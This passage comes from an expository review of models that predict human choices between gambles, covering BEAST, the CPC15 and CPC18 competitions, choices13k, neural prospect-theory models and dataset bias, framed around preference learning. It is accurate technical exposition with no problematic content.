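and the three are equally likely. β and θ also vary between simulated people. With both in the middle of their fitted ranges (1.3 and 0.5), the probability is 57% before feedback, 39% after one trial with feedback and 20% after 19. The unbiased tool favours the option that is better in most draws, so its growing share produces the drift towards options that usually pay more.

Here is what the tools do with the sure 3 and the 80% chance of 4:

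| Tool | Sure 3 becomes | Gamble becomes | Average lead of the sure 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | 3 | 4 with probability 0.8, otherwise 0 | −0.2 |
| Uniform | 3 | 4 or 0 with equal probability | +1 |
| Sign | 4 | 4 with probability 0.8, otherwise 0 | +0.8 |
| Pessimistic | 3 | 0 | +3 |

Suppose someone imagines three outcomes. In the two from the unbiased tool, the sure option gives 3 and the gamble gives 4. In the one from the pessimistic tool, the sure option gives 3 and the gamble gives 0. The sure option averages 3 and the gamble 2.67, so the sure option leads by 0.33. The gamble's expected value is higher by 0.2, which cuts that lead to 0.13. The person takes the sure 3 unless the noise is below −0.13.

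With stakes this small, noise determines many of the choices. A simulated person with mid-range settings, who imagines two outcomes and has noise with a standard deviation of 3.5, takes the gamble about 44% of the time before feedback and about 51% by the last trial. The students went from 42% to 65%. BEAST gets the starting point and the direction right here, but the students' change was much larger.

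BEAST counts money at face value, with no utility curve, and has no probability weighting function. Apparent risk aversion comes from the biased draws.

### The result of CPC15

Twenty-five teams submitted a model. The rules required every model to reproduce all 14 anomalies, and four models failed to do so. The 12 highest-ranked entries were all variants of BEAST. The winner, by Doron Cohen and Oded Cohen, added a dislike of complicated gambles when the payoffs are spread widely. It had an ENO of 13.5, compared with 12.1 for BEAST.

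I would not read too much into the clean sweep, one might say, because more than half of the entries started from BEAST.

The organisers had published BEAST's code and fitted the model to reproduce the same anomalies that every entry had to reproduce. A comparison outside the ranking is better evidence, because in it expected utility with noise had a mean squared error of 0.0183 on the test problems, nearly twice BEAST's 0.0098.

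Machine learning without psychology predicted choices poorly. *From Anomalies to Forecasts* counts four entries that used little more than the numbers describing each problem, and entries of this kind ranked near the bottom. *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions* (2019) reports that a wide range of standard algorithms also did badly, and suggests that there was too little data. After the competition, Erev and colleagues trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. Given only the description of each problem, it would have come last. When they added 13 features based on the psychology behind BEAST, such as how often one option pays more than the other, its error was the same as BEAST's. This suggests that the psychology behind BEAST matters more than its exact formula.

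### CPC18

The 2018 competition, CPC18, reused the 150 problems from CPC15 and added 60 for training and 60 for the test, for a total of 270. Both options could now have up to ten outcomes. *Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning* (Plonsky, Apel and colleagues, 2019) describes the main track, in which entrants predicted how often people would choose each option in each of five blocks of five trials.

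The organisers supplied two models to beat, an updated BEAST with an ENO of 18.5 and Psychological Forest with an ENO of 19.8. Psychological Forest is a hybrid model, a random forest with 31 inputs. Of these, 14 describe the problem, 16 are hand-made features such as the difference in expected value or in the chance of regret, and one is BEAST's prediction.

Twenty teams submitted models. The winner kept the inputs of Psychological Forest but replaced the random forest with gradient boosting, which adds small decision trees one at a time, each trained on the errors left by the previous ones. Its ENO was 23.7. A variant of BEAST with no machine learning came second with 22.7, and the difference was not statistically significant. The only entry that used no behavioural theory came 16th with 15.2, which was significantly worse than the winner.

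The ranking is imprecise because it rests on only 60 problems. Fourteen entries were not significantly worse than the winner, and the lowest-ranked of these had an ENO of 15.4, almost the same as the theory-free entry's. The competition therefore gives decent evidence that theory helps when models have only 210 problems to learn from, but little evidence that a hybrid beats a well-tuned behavioural model.

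The winner's predictions also correlated at 0.96 with those of BEAST, so the trees mostly made small corrections to BEAST. *Predicting human decisions with behavioural theories and machine learning* (Plonsky, Apel and colleagues, 2025) calls the winning model BEAST-GB and reports that it also did well on larger datasets.

### Described gambles without feedback

BEAST came out of research on feedback, so older theories might do better on the problems they were made for. Plonsky and colleagues tested this on choices people made before any feedback, in problems with known odds. They fitted the older models to 182 problems and tested all the models on 48 others. They also gave a random forest each model's predictions and the description of the problem.

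| Model | ENO on its own | ENO as an input to a random forest |
|---|---|---|
| BEAST | 15.2 | 16.8 |
| CPT with noise | 7.2 | 7.6 |
| Decision by sampling | 3.2 | 4.5 |
| CPT without noise | 1.0 | 6.1 |
| Priority heuristic | 0.6 | 3.7 |

(Decision by sampling is a theory in which people count how often a payoff or probability compares well with others that they see or remember.)

The priority heuristic scores so badly largely because it is deterministic, so it can only predict that everybody or nobody will choose an option. Suppose that 75% of people choose the gamble in one problem and 100% in another. A deterministic model does best by predicting 100% for both, which gives a mean squared error of 0.031, about three times BEAST's error in this test. If the model got the majority choice wrong in the first problem, its squared error on that problem alone would be 0.56.

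The 2008 competition shows that much of the penalty comes from the missing noise. On described gambles, CPT predicted the majority choice in 93% of the problems without noise and 95% with it, but its ENO was only 2 without noise and 81 with it. The random forest partly corrects for missing noise, because it can turn an all-or-nothing prediction into a graded one. The priority heuristic still comes last after this correction, so its lack of noise isn't its only problem.

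BEAST's lead over CPT with noise is harder to interpret. BEAST's parameters were also fitted to choices made after feedback and to problems with unknown odds, while the other models were fitted only to the kind of data they were tested on. Plonsky and colleagues regard this as a handicap for BEAST, because it wasn't tuned to the subset being tested. But BEAST was also fitted to more data, and its designers had developed it on 90 problems from the same family.

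The form of the noise may matter too. In CPC15, 97% of choices without feedback favoured a sure 3 over a sure 2. Only 68% favoured a sure 18 over an even chance of winning 64 or losing 33, although the lead in expected value was larger (2.5 instead of 1). A Boltzmann model based on expected value, with β set to match the first problem, would predict more than 99.9% in the second. People evidently choose less consistently when payoffs vary widely. BEAST captures this because imagined outcomes from a wide gamble vary a lot. The version of CPT that did so well in 2008 did so by dividing the difference in value by a measure of the payoffs' spread. The version in the table uses a plain Boltzmann rule, so some of CPT's deficit may come from the noise rather than its account of value, and CPT wins on some other datasets.

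CPT's fitted loss-aversion coefficient was 1.14, compared with the median of 2.25 that Tversky and Kahneman found, and its value function was nearly straight. On these problems, even CPT describes people as choosing roughly by expected value.

### Predicting individuals

All these results concern average choice rates. CPC18 also had a track for predicting individuals' choices, which is closer to what a preference learner has to do. The organisers picked 30 people and withheld each person's choices in five problems. Entrants could use that person's 625 choices in 25 other problems, and other people's choices in those five.

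The simplest baseline predicted that each person would choose as the average person did in the same problem. None of the 12 entries beat it. The winning entry was little more than an average over other people, and its mean squared error was 0.0941, compared with 0.0940 for the baseline. This is a typical error of about 31 percentage points in predicting an individual's choices, whereas the winner of the main track had a typical error of about 8 points in predicting the average choice rate.

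One reason may be that people's quirks don't carry over well from one kind of problem to another. In CPC15, Erev and colleagues found almost no correlation between overweighting rare events and the reversal between the two versions of the 3-or-4 problem. The correlation between loss aversion and risk aversion in a gamble with a small chance of a large prize was only 0.07.

BEAST also has trouble predicting individuals' choices. Without feedback, the students repeated their previous choice 87% of the time, but BEAST predicts less than 65%. The model draws new imagined outcomes for every choice, and it could match the students better if it assumed that people keep the same draws for longer. That change would not affect its predictions of average choice rates, so the main rankings of CPC15 and CPC18 can't show which version is right.

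The individual track was a hard test because the baseline used at least 90 other people's choices in the same problem it was predicting. A preference learner in a new situation has no such choices to average, so a person's earlier choices might be more useful there. A few answers from each new person did help in the Zurich data, but those answers were exact sums of money for similar two-outcome gambles, which give more information about a person than a choice between two options does.

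## Neural networks trained on thousands of gambles

A neural network can represent almost any relation between a choice problem and the rate at which people choose each option, but it has to learn that relation from examples, and the competitions provided at most 210 problems. A standard network given only the numbers that describe each CPC15 problem had a mean squared error of 0.074 on the test problems, compared with 0.0099 for BEAST. The network's predictions were typically off from the observed choice rate by about 27 percentage points, and BEAST's by about 10.

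*Behavior-Based Machine-Learning* (2016) describes a CPC15 entry that combined learning algorithms with behavioural features. It beat every entry that was not a variant of BEAST, but not BEAST itself, and the paper suggested that a larger training set might help. In *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions*, David Bourgin, Joshua Peterson and colleagues addressed the shortage of data by training a network on an existing theory's predictions before training it on human choices, and by collecting a much larger dataset.

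### A head start from theory

Simulating choices takes almost no effort, so Bourgin and colleagues generated about 100,000 random problems of the CPC15 type, used BEAST to predict the choice rate in each, and trained a network to reproduce those predictions. They then continued the training on real choices, adjusting the network in very small steps to preserve what it had learned from BEAST. They call the pretrained network a cognitive model prior because it starts with a theory's predictions, as a Bayesian starts with a prior belief.

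This network had an error of 0.0053 on CPC15, compared with 0.0070 for the best earlier combination of BEAST and machine learning. On CPC18 its error was 0.0048, against 0.0057 for the competition's winner. Once trained, it predicted choices from the description of a problem alone, without features designed by psychologists.

Unlike the competitions, these tests were not blind. The test results were already public, and the researchers chose the network's design after trying about 20,000 settings. They also warn that small test sets are unreliable. BEAST's error varied a lot between random sets of 210 problems, and much less between sets of about 6,500.

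### Choices13k

To get more data, they recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Their dataset, choices13k, contains 242,879 judgments on 13,006 problems, with an average of 16 people per problem. Participants each faced 20 problems, and in 16 of them they saw both options' payoffs after every choice. Participants earned 75 cents plus 10% of their winnings from one problem. A "judgment" seems to mean one person's five choices in a problem, since *From Predictive Algorithms to Automatic Generation of Anomalies* (2024) counts over a million decisions in the same data.

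The large dataset let the researchers test how the benefit of pretraining depends on the amount of training data. After training on about 100 problems, the network had an error of 0.016 with pretraining and 0.039 without it. After about 400 problems, the pretrained network's error was 0.0138, slightly lower than that of a random forest trained on all 10,400 training problems. With the full training set, the errors were 0.00945 with pretraining and 0.00947 without it, so the human data alone gave the network almost everything useful it could have gained from BEAST.

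### From expected utility to an unconstrained network

Peterson and colleagues used choices13k to compare classes of theories. They kept the 9,831 problems with stated odds and feedback, trained each model on about 9,000 of them, and tested it on the remaining 1,000 or so. They repeated this with 50 random splits and averaged the errors.

Researchers usually test expected utility with a particular formula for the utility function, such as a power of the payoff. If the model predicts badly, either the theory or just the formula may be wrong. Peterson and colleagues avoided this ambiguity by having a small neural network learn the utility function, while keeping the rest of expected utility and the Boltzmann rule. Gradient descent calculates how a small change in each of the network's weights would affect the prediction error, then adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce it. After many repetitions,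 the network should have learned something close to the best utility function for these data.

The same method works for theories with fewer constraints. Seror (2026), in *A Random Rule Model*, retrained these model classes on the same 9,831 problems, and the last column of the table gives the resulting errors. The accuracies are from Peterson and colleagues' original article.

| Model class | What it learns | Majority choices predicted | MSE |
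|---|---|---|---|
| Neural expected utility | A utility function | 81.41% | 0.0222 |
| Neural prospect theory | A utility function and a probability weighting function | 82.33% | 0.0206 |
| Neural CPT | The same, with rank-based weights and separate weighting for gains and losses | – | 0.0215 |
| Value-based | Any rule that gives each gamble a value of its own | – | 0.0192 |
| Context-dependent | Any relation between the two gambles and the choice | 84.81% | 0.0134 |
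| Mixture of theories | Two utility functions, two weighting functions, and when to use each | 84.15% | 0.0114 |

The simplest model, expected value, treats every dollar as equally valuable. Comparing it with expected utility tests whether people value money nonlinearly. The learned utility function flattens as sums grow and treats gains and losses differently, much as earlier theorists had proposed, but it predicts choices better than any of their formulas.

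Neural prospect theory adds a learned function that distorts probabilities. It overweights medium and low probabilities, but much less than in most earlier work, which Peterson and colleagues attribute partly to their wider range of problems. They also found that cumulative prospect theory (CPT) beats the older form of prospect theory when the number of problems is as small as in earlier experiments, but loses to it when there are more. Unlike CPT, the older form can predict that people will prefer a plainly worse option.

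Prospect theory still calculates a gamble's value by adding up one term per outcome. The value-based class drops this restriction, so it can represent, for example, a dislike of gambles with many outcomes. In Peterson and colleagues' results, removing the restriction improved predictions more than moving from expected utility to prospect theory did. In Seror's rerun, the two improvements are about the same size.

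All of these models give a gamble the same value whatever the alternative is. Suppose that 75% of people choose A over B (odds of 3 to 1) and 75% choose B over C. Under the Boltzmann rule, a value-based model must multiply the odds, so it predicts that people choose A over C at 9 to 1, or 90% of the time. The context-dependent network can predict any rate, including a cycle in which most people choose C over A. Dropping the restriction that a gamble's value can't depend on the alternative reduced the error by about twice as much as all the previous steps, from expected utility to the value-based class, combined.

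Peterson and colleagues also tested 21 well-known theories from the literature, and none of them beat prospect theory.

### Small differences in accuracy

The classes in the table differ little in accuracy but substantially in MSE. The unconstrained network's MSE is 39% lower than expected utility's, while its accuracy is 3.4 percentage points higher, which is 34 problems in a test set of 1,000.

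The percentage of majority choices a model predicts doesn't measure whether it gets the size of each majority right. Peterson and colleagues found some of the largest differences between the unconstrained network and the simpler theories in problems where every outcome of one gamble is better than every outcome of the other. In such problems, a simple theory can easily predict which gamble most people choose and still be wrong about what share of people choose it.

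Accuracy is also noisy when people are closely divided. The average choice rate of 15 or so people can easily have a standard error of 0.10, as in the dataset entry described earlier. If 55% of the population would choose an option, then with that standard error a majority of the sample will choose the other option about 31% of the time, and no model can predict these reversals.

Which model is best depends on the measure. The unconstrained network predicts the majority choice slightly more often than the mixture of theories, but the mixture has the lower MSE.

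### Why the other gamble matters

To find out what the unconstrained network had learned, Peterson and colleagues kept the structure of prospect theory but let its functions depend on the rest of the problem. Predictions barely improved when the utility of a payoff could depend on the other payoffs in the same gamble, but improved markedly when it could also depend on the payoffs of the competing gamble. Adding information about the probabilities helped only a little more.

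One interpretation is that people value the same sum differently depending on what they compare it with. Another is that some comparisons are harder, so that people choose less consistently. These results can't fully separate the two. Under the Boltzmann rule, the log-odds of choosing A are

log [P(A) / P(B)] = β [V(A) − V(B)]

If a particular alternative doubles every utility in the problem, the values of both gambles double, and so do the log-odds, just as they would if β doubled. A model whose utilities depend on both gambles can therefore predict more consistent choices in some problems than in others, even if people value money the same way throughout. A model whose utilities depend on one gamble at a time can't do this reliably, because it computes each gamble's utilities without information about the alternative.

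The design of a preference learner depends on which interpretation is right. If only the noise changes, the learner can keep one utility function for the person and adjust β to the problem's difficulty. If the values themselves change, there may be no single utility function to find.

The mixture of theories is a more readable model that takes context into account. It learns two utility functions and two weighting functions, and values a gamble as

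V = Σ [m u₁(xᵢ) + (1 − m) u₂(xᵢ)] × [k w₁(pᵢ) + (1 − k) w₂(pᵢ)]

Two small networks take both gambles as input and set m and k, which lie between 0 and 1. If one gamble is better in every outcome, the model skips this calculation and predicts a fixed rate of mistakes, also learned from the data.

The two learned utility functions and two learned weighting functions have familiar forms. One utility function treats gains and losses symmetrically, and the other is loss-averse. One weighting function leaves probabilities unchanged, and the other overweights small ones. Which utility function applies depends mostly on the largest and smallest payoffs and how widely the payoffs vary.

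In an example with invented numbers, a gamble offers an even chance of winning or losing 10, and the loss-averse function counts losses double. With undistorted probabilities, the gamble is worth 0 under the symmetric function and −5 under the loss-averse one. It is worth −1 if the alternative leads the model to set m at 0.8, and −4 if a different alternative leads the model to set m at 0.2. A learner that assumed this model could not describe the person with one loss-aversion coefficient, because the coefficient would be 1.2 in the first problem and 1.8 in the second.

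Seror gets almost the same predictive accuracy without utility functions. The Random Rule Model combines twelve fixed rules, such as "choose the option with the better worst outcome", and learns how much weight to give each rule in a given problem. Its MSE is 0.0117, compared with 0.0114 for the mixture of theories.

One of the twelve rules always chooses the left option and another always chooses the right, whatever the gambles are. Together they receive about 54% of the weight, and more when the gambles are hard to compare. An equal mixture of the two is a coin flip, so these rules let the model vary the amount of noise from problem to problem. Without them the MSE rises to 0.0201, about the same as for neural prospect theory. This supports the view that much of the effect of context is a change in how consistently people choose. Seror interprets the two rules as inattention among online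 participants, but cautions that they may also absorb errors left by the other rules.

The mixture of theories is also much more flexible than you would expect from its familiar components. When Seror refitted the models to randomly shuffled choice rates, the mixture's restrictiveness was only about 0.2, compared with about 1 for the rule model, so the mixture can fit a lot of noise.

### Averages and individuals

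Each person could have both of the mixture's utility functions, or different people could have different ones. Seror points out that choice rates alone can't show which is true.

To predict individuals' choices, Peterson and colleagues started from the mixture fitted to everyone and adjusted its parameters to each person. Its mean squared error (MSE) was 0.058, against 0.063 for prospect theory, so its predictions typically missed by about 24 percentage points instead of 25. This advantage is far smaller than for averages across people, where the mixture's MSE was little more than half that of neural prospect theory.

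*To each their own theory* (2023) compared many theories on individual people and found that almost every theory fitted some subgroup best. The mixture of theories explained the choices of the most people, but prospect theory also did well, as did regret theory, in which people care about what they would have got from the other option. A learner that uses the same observation model for everyone will therefore misdescribe some people, even if that model is the best on average.

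### Trees that start from BEAST

Peterson and colleagues treated the unconstrained network as an estimate of the best achievable prediction. Later models have beaten it by a wide margin. The strongest result comes from BEAST-GB, the hybrid of BEAST and boosted decision trees that won CPC18. Plonsky and colleagues published the full analysis in *Nature Human Behaviour* in November 2025, and their 2024 preprint gives detailed results for choices13k.

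In the preprint by Plonsky and colleagues, BEAST-GB has an MSE of 0.00842 on the same 9,831 problems, again averaged over 50 splits. Its completeness is 96.2%, meaning it achieves 96.2% of the possible reduction in error from random guessing to the noise floor. This floor doesn't depend on any particular network being optimal. Most of BEAST-GB's remaining error is sampling noise.

Seror instead measures completeness on a scale from neural expected utility's error (0%) to that of the mixture of theories (100%), where the rule model scores about 97%. If BEAST-GB's error were the 100% mark, the rule model would score about 76%.

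Much of BEAST-GB's lead on this dataset comes from using decision trees with well-chosen inputs, and the psychological features add a smaller but statistically clear improvement. When Plonsky and colleagues removed BEAST's prediction from the inputs, the error hardly changed. Removing only the hand-made psychological features raised it to 0.00877, and removing both raised it to 0.00915. Even without both, the model does much better than the unconstrained network in Seror's rerun. Seror also trained boosted trees on summary statistics of the gambles and got an error of 0.0096.

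The preprint also qualifies an earlier defeat for BEAST. Peterson and colleagues had found that BEAST fell behind their best network as the training set grew. With its original parameters, BEAST is only 65.8% complete on choices13k. A simplified version that Plonsky and colleagues refitted to the new data reached 88.3%, about the same as the unconstrained network. (BEAST may have had an advantage here, because choices13k uses the same procedure for generating problems as the competition for which it was built.)

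### How much data each kind of model needs

A model trained on only 100 to 200 problems needs a good theory to start from. BEAST-GB trained on 176 problems, or 2% of the training set, predicted choices better than one of Peterson and colleagues' neural networks trained on about 9,000.

With around 2,000 problems, learning the curves inside a theory becomes worthwhile, instead of choosing formulas for them. Neural prospect theory needed about a fifth of the training data, or 1,800 problems, to outperform the published versions of prospect theory. Neural expected utility needed about a quarter.

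More flexible models need several thousand training problems. The mixture of theories overtook Seror's rule model only with more than about 70% of the training data, or roughly 6,200 problems, and the unconstrained network needed even more. Even with all of choices13k, Bourgin and colleagues got lower errors from a network with most of its connections removed than from a full one, which suggests that the full network still had too little data.

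These thresholds apply to predicting the average choice rate on problems answered by about 16 people each. A preference learner that serves one person will never see thousands of that person's choices between gambles. It could learn the general shape of the utility and weighting functions from a large population, then adjust a few parameters to fit the person's own choices, much as Peterson and colleagues did with the mixture of theories. *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* (2021) recommends that roboticists use models of this kind to infer people's preferences.

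## Why the ranking of gamble models changes with the dataset

BEAST and models built on it won both CPC15 and CPC18. Three versions of cumulative prospect theory (CPT) entered CPC15, and the best of them had 1.87 times BEAST's error. But in the largest comparison of published theories of risky choice, a version of CPT came first.

*The Wisdom of Model Crowds* (He, Analytis and Bhatia, 2021) tested 58 models on 19 datasets from earlier experiments, with 825 people and 76,910 choices. All the problems stated the odds and offered gambles with at most two outcomes, and nobody received feedback. The researchers fitted each model to each person's choices in nine tenths of that person's problems, then used it to predict the person's choices in the rest. CPT with a weighting function that Drazen Prelec proposed in 1998 had the lowest mean squared error (MSE). By the share of wrong predictions, CPT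 did best only on problems that mixed gains and losses, and a model with separate emotional and deliberate systems did best on problems with only gains.

In a comparison by He and colleagues, models with a nonlinear utility function got 17% of choices wrong on average on problems with gains only, and models without one got 34% wrong. They concluded that nonlinear utilities and distorted probabilities are key to predicting risky choice. BEAST has neither, but the comparison didn't include it because they excluded all models that need simulation to make a prediction.

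### Why CPT won this time

Agassi and Plonsky (2024), in *Beyond analytic bounds*, repeated the comparison with the addition of BEAST, which Plonsky helped design. They found four of the 19 datasets unusable. In three, the files matched people's choices to the wrong problems. In the fourth, people faced many problems twice, so the same problem could appear in both the training and the test data. CPT still came first on the other 15 datasets, which contain 1,565 problems.

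BEAST predicted choices fairly well on the mixed problems but badly on the gain problems. It gives the difference in expected value a fixed weight, which was too large for many of these experiments. Agassi and Plonsky therefore built AdaBEAST, which drops the separate expected-value term and gives each biased sampling tool its own probability. In AdaBEAST, some people can also imagine many outcomes. Someone who imagines a hundred outcomes from the stated odds will still choose roughly by expected value, but the model no longer requires this of everyone.

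On gains, AdaBEAST's MSE was 0.089 lower than BEAST's, a large difference given that always predicting one half scores 0.25. AdaBEAST ranked fifth on mixed problems and tenth on gains. CPT still led AdaBEAST by 0.005 on mixed problems (statistically significant) and by 0.003 on gains (not significant). A model can therefore come close to CPT without a utility curve or a weighting function, so He and colleagues' conclusion about what a good model needs looks too strong.

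The absence of feedback can't fully explain CPT's win, because BEAST beat CPT even on the CPC18 problems without feedback. The choice of problems seems to matter more. BEAST did worst on data from Neil Stewart and colleagues, who designed their sets of problems to show that people's choices on a problem depend on the other problems in the experiment. In the original collection, 256 of the 343 people who chose between gains came from Stewart's studies, so the ranking on gains mostly reflects how well the models predict choices on those problems.

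AdaBEAST beat all 58 models on the only two datasets in which the experimenters drew every problem at random. This is suggestive, but the two datasets have only 90 participants between them, and one comes from the paper that introduced BEAST.

The ranking also depends on whose choices the models predict. Agassi and Plonsky predicted each person's choices by averaging a model's predictions for everyone else in the experiment. On mixed problems, BEAST and AdaBEAST now ranked among the top three, less than 0.002 behind CPT. On gains, salience theory ranked first, 0.002 ahead of AdaBEAST. In salience theory, people give more weight to payoffs that stand out against the alternative. None of these differences was statistically significant.

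One likely reason is that CPT is flexible enough to capture a person's quirks, which helps only when the model has data on that person's earlier choices. A preference learner that serves one person usually has such data, so CPT's advantage with familiar people is relevant to it. But that advantage holds only on average. He et al. found that no model was best for most people, and that averaging the five or ten models that best fitted a person's earlier choices predicted choices better than any single model.

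Erev, Tarabeih and Barkan (2026), in *On the Cost of Conforming to Reviewers’ Expectations*, still read the competitions as a challenge to prospect theory. They argue that people doubt the stated odds and use the description to recall similar past situations. They also recommend competitions because entrants can choose their assumptions freely. However, the organisers choose the procedure that generates the problems, and Agassi and Plonsky's work suggests that this choice can determine which assumptions win.

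### Laboratory students and online workers

A neural network trained on people's choices also learns the peculiarities of those people and of how the experiment was run. In *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making*, Thomas, Straub and colleagues (2024) tested how much this matters by training models on either CPC15, which Israeli students completed in a laboratory, or choices13k, which came from online workers. They then tested each model on both datasets and on CPC18. The same procedure generated the problems in CPC15 and choices13k, so differences between those two are more likely to come from the people or the experimental setup.

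| Model | Trained on | MSE on CPC15 | MSE on choices13k | MSE on CPC18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEAST | CPC15 | 0.0098 | 0.0253 | 0.0076 |
| Network pretrained on BEAST | CPC15 | 0.0053 | 0.0277 | 0.0064 |
| The same network with added noise | CPC15, with the noise fitted to choices13k | 0.0143 | 0.0153 | 0.0148 |
| Network pretrained on BEAST | choices13k | 0.0138 | 0.0100 | 0.0156 |
| Network without pretraining | choices13k | 0.0194 | 0.0130 | 0.0238 |

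These errors are comparable only within a column, because choices13k has fewer people per problem and so more sampling noise. On the laboratory problems of CPC15, both networks trained on thousands of online problems did worse than BEAST, which its designers had fitted to 90 problems. The network trained on laboratory data did just as badly on the online problems.

The network without pretraining is a weaker rebuild of the one by Bourgin and colleagues. The original had an error of 0.0095 on choices13k, and the pretrained version came close to that. But the pretrained version's error on CPC15 was still more than twice that of the network trained on laboratory data.

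To find the cause, Thomas and colleagues compared the two kinds of network and found that they disagreed most when one option was clearly better. In those problems, the network trained on online choices predicted choice rates closer to 50%. People's choices followed the same pattern in problems where one gamble stochastically dominates the other, meaning that it offers at least as good a chance of reaching any given amount and a better chance of reaching some. In 95% of such problems in CPC15, between 84% and 100% of choices went to the better gamble. The corresponding range in choices13k was 62% to 97%. Having fewer people per problem would widen the range but not lower its midpoint from about 92% to about 80%.

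Thomas and colleagues therefore proposed that the online participants chose more randomly. To test this, they took the prediction p of the network trained on CPC15 and transformed it:

P(online) = 0.276 × 0.5 + 0.724 × σ(0.62 × log[p / (1 − p)])

Here σ converts log-odds back into a probability. The formula treats 27.6% of participants as guessing and the rest as choosing like laboratory participants, but less consistently. It turns a prediction of 95% into 76% and one of 60% into 55%.

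Estimating only the two noise parameters from choices13k reduced the error on held-out online problems from 0.0277 to 0.0153, which closed 70% of the gap to the best network trained on choices13k. The same change made predictions for the laboratory data much worse.

This is good evidence for extra noise but not proof. The laboratory network was trained on few human choices, and moving an overconfident prediction towards one half reduces its squared error even if people are no noisier. The dominated gambles are better evidence because they let us compare people's choices directly. Seror's results on choices13k also fit with inattention.

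The experiments also differed in other ways, including pay and the number of rounds with feedback. Laboratory data may not be the right standard, since Thomas and colleagues cite one study in which online workers did better than laboratory participants on an attention check.

If the noise explanation is right, a preference learner that assumes laboratory noise will overestimate how much online workers' choices reveal about their values. Suppose that, with laboratory noise, a person with one set of values would choose an option 1% of the time, and a person with another set 20% of the time. The learner would treat that choice as 20 to 1 evidence for the second set. With the noise that Thomas and colleagues estimated for online workers, the probabilities are about 18% and 35%, so the evidence is only about 2 to 1.

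### BEAST-GB on other people's experiments

BEAST-GB, the hybrid model that won CPC18, had so far done well only on the kind of problems BEAST was designed for. Plonsky and colleagues therefore tested it on the 15 usable datasets from He and colleagues. The models had to predict how often new people would choose each option in new problems.

With its original parameters, BEAST was only 36% complete, compared with 88.9% on CPC18. The best version of CPT reached 93.8%. BEAST-GB reached 94.8%, even though BEAST's predictions were among its inputs. Those predictions were badly biased, but they ranked the problems roughly correctly (their rank correlation with people's choice rates was 0.82). Decision trees can correct this kind of bias. If BEAST predicts that 95% of people will choose an option when only 70% do, the trees can learn to lower such predictions.

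BEAST-GB's lead over CPT was statistically significant but small, and the two models were trained differently. BEAST-GB was trained directly on choice rates, which the test also measured, whereas CPT's predictions were averages over models fitted to individuals.

Plonsky and colleagues then trained BEAST-GB on 14 of the datasets and tested it on the fifteenth. Its average completeness fell to 85.3%, so the share of predictable variation it missed rose from about 5% to 15%. Even 85.3% may be too high an estimate, because seven of the 15 datasets come from a single paper by Stewart and colleagues. When one of those was the test set, the training data still included six closely related datasets.

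Some problems appeared in more than one experiment, so BEAST-GB could be compared with a simple method that predicts people will choose as others did when they faced the same problem in another experiment. BEAST-GB's error on these problems was 0.0123, about 10% lower than the simple method's, and none of the older behavioural models beat the simple method. An observed choice rate reflects one small sample and the peculiarities of one experiment, whereas BEAST-GB combines evidence from many problems. These figures come from a 2024 preprint, and the 2025 article by Plonsky and colleagues also reports that BEAST-GB outperforms this kind of method.

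### Gambles described in words

Outside the laboratory, people often get a verbal description of their options instead of exact odds. Marantz and Plonsky (2025), in *Predicting Human Choice Between Textually Described Lotteries*, studied 1,000 problems in which a language model had turned numerical gambles into short descriptions without numbers. About 31 people answered each problem, and their bonuses depended on the underlying gambles.

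In one problem, people choose between a sure 1 and a gamble that pays 5 with probability 0.23 and 2 otherwise. The gamble always pays more, so on the numbers alone nobody should take the sure 1. But the description presented the sure option's consistency as a virtue and the gamble as suited to people who seek excitement, so a cautious reader could reasonably choose the sure 1. A preference learner given only the numbers would treat that choice as an error or infer that the person prefers less money.

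The researchers trained their models on 900 problems and tested them on the other 100. In the table below, fine-tuning means further training an existing language model, such as OpenAI's GPT-4o from 2024.

| Method | MSE on described gambles |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o fine-tuned on these problems and on numerical gambles | 0.0110 |
| GPT-4o fine-tuned on these problems only | 0.0121 |
| GPT-4o fine-tuned on these problems and on choices simulated by BEAST | 0.0123 |
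| Small network that uses a numerical encoding of each text | 0.0138 |
| Language model that answers as if it were a participant | 0.0170 |
| The same, with personalities inspired by BEAST | 0.0220 |
| Decision trees that use BEAST-style features extracted by a language model | 0.0395 |

Adding BEAST did not help in any of these comparisons. The order reversed on numerical gambles from choices13k, where BEAST-GB had an error of 0.0094 and fine-tuned GPT-4o had 0.0104. Each test used only about 100 problems, so this 0.0010 gap is weak evidence of a real difference, as is the 0.0002 gap between GPT-4o with and without BEAST's simulated choices. The evidence that BEAST-style features did poorly is much stronger.

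That result may be due more to the translation than to the theory. To compute the features, a language model had to infer details from a vague sentence, such as which option had the better worst outcome. If its interpretation differed from the participants', the features would be wrong even if people do think about worst outcomes. Marantz and Plonsky also note that they tried only BEAST, so another theory might have helped.

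### Checks on a model's ranking

A preference learner applies its choice model to people and problems outside the original experiment. A few checks can show in advance whether the model's ranking is likely to hold there.

The analyst should test a model on another laboratory's data by holding out everything from one research group, including all of its related experiments. Networks trained on choices13k failed this kind of test. They predicted held-out online choices well but predicted laboratory data less accurately than a much simpler model did.

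An analyst could test a model by varying the problem generator along two properties that He and colleagues use to describe datasets. The first is the gap in expected value between the options, divided by the smaller expected value. The second is the correlation between payoffs and their probabilities, which is negative in most of their datasets, so large prizes tend to be unlikely. If a model fails this test, its errors will grow on problems that its original generator rarely produced, as when BEAST dropped from 88.9% to 36%.

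To distinguish extra randomness from a different valuation, the analyst can keep the model's valuation fixed and refit only its noise to the new data, as Thomas and colleagues did. If this removes most of the error, the people in the new dataset probably value the gambles much as the original people did but choose less consistently. A learner that uses the Boltzmann model can then keep its valuation, lower β, and allow for guessing.

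If a clear majority of the new people prefer the option that the model ranks lower, the model's valuation is wrong for them, and refitting the noise won't fix that. Giving people the same problem twice also helps to distinguish different values from guessing, since people with different values should repeat their choices, while people who guess often won't.

Model comparisons should report transfer error next to held-out error. If the order of the models changes between the two, that is a warning sign that the ranking depends on the dataset. On held-out choices13k problems, for example, the network without pretraining had about half of BEAST's error, but on CPC15 it had about twice as much. The transfer result also needs a reference point, such as the same model trained on the new data or the choice rates from an earlier experiment with the same problems.

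## Predicting play in one-shot games

Each player in a game has to guess what the other will do, whereas an experimenter can state the odds of a gamble. A person's move therefore depends on what they expect from their opponent, as well as on their values and how consistently they choose, and a preference learner has to account for all three.

Most of this research uses simple games in which two strangers see a table of payoffs, choose at the same time, and play each game only once. They get no feedback between games, so they can't learn from experience or build a reputation. Using only the payoff table, a model has to predict what share of people will choose each action.

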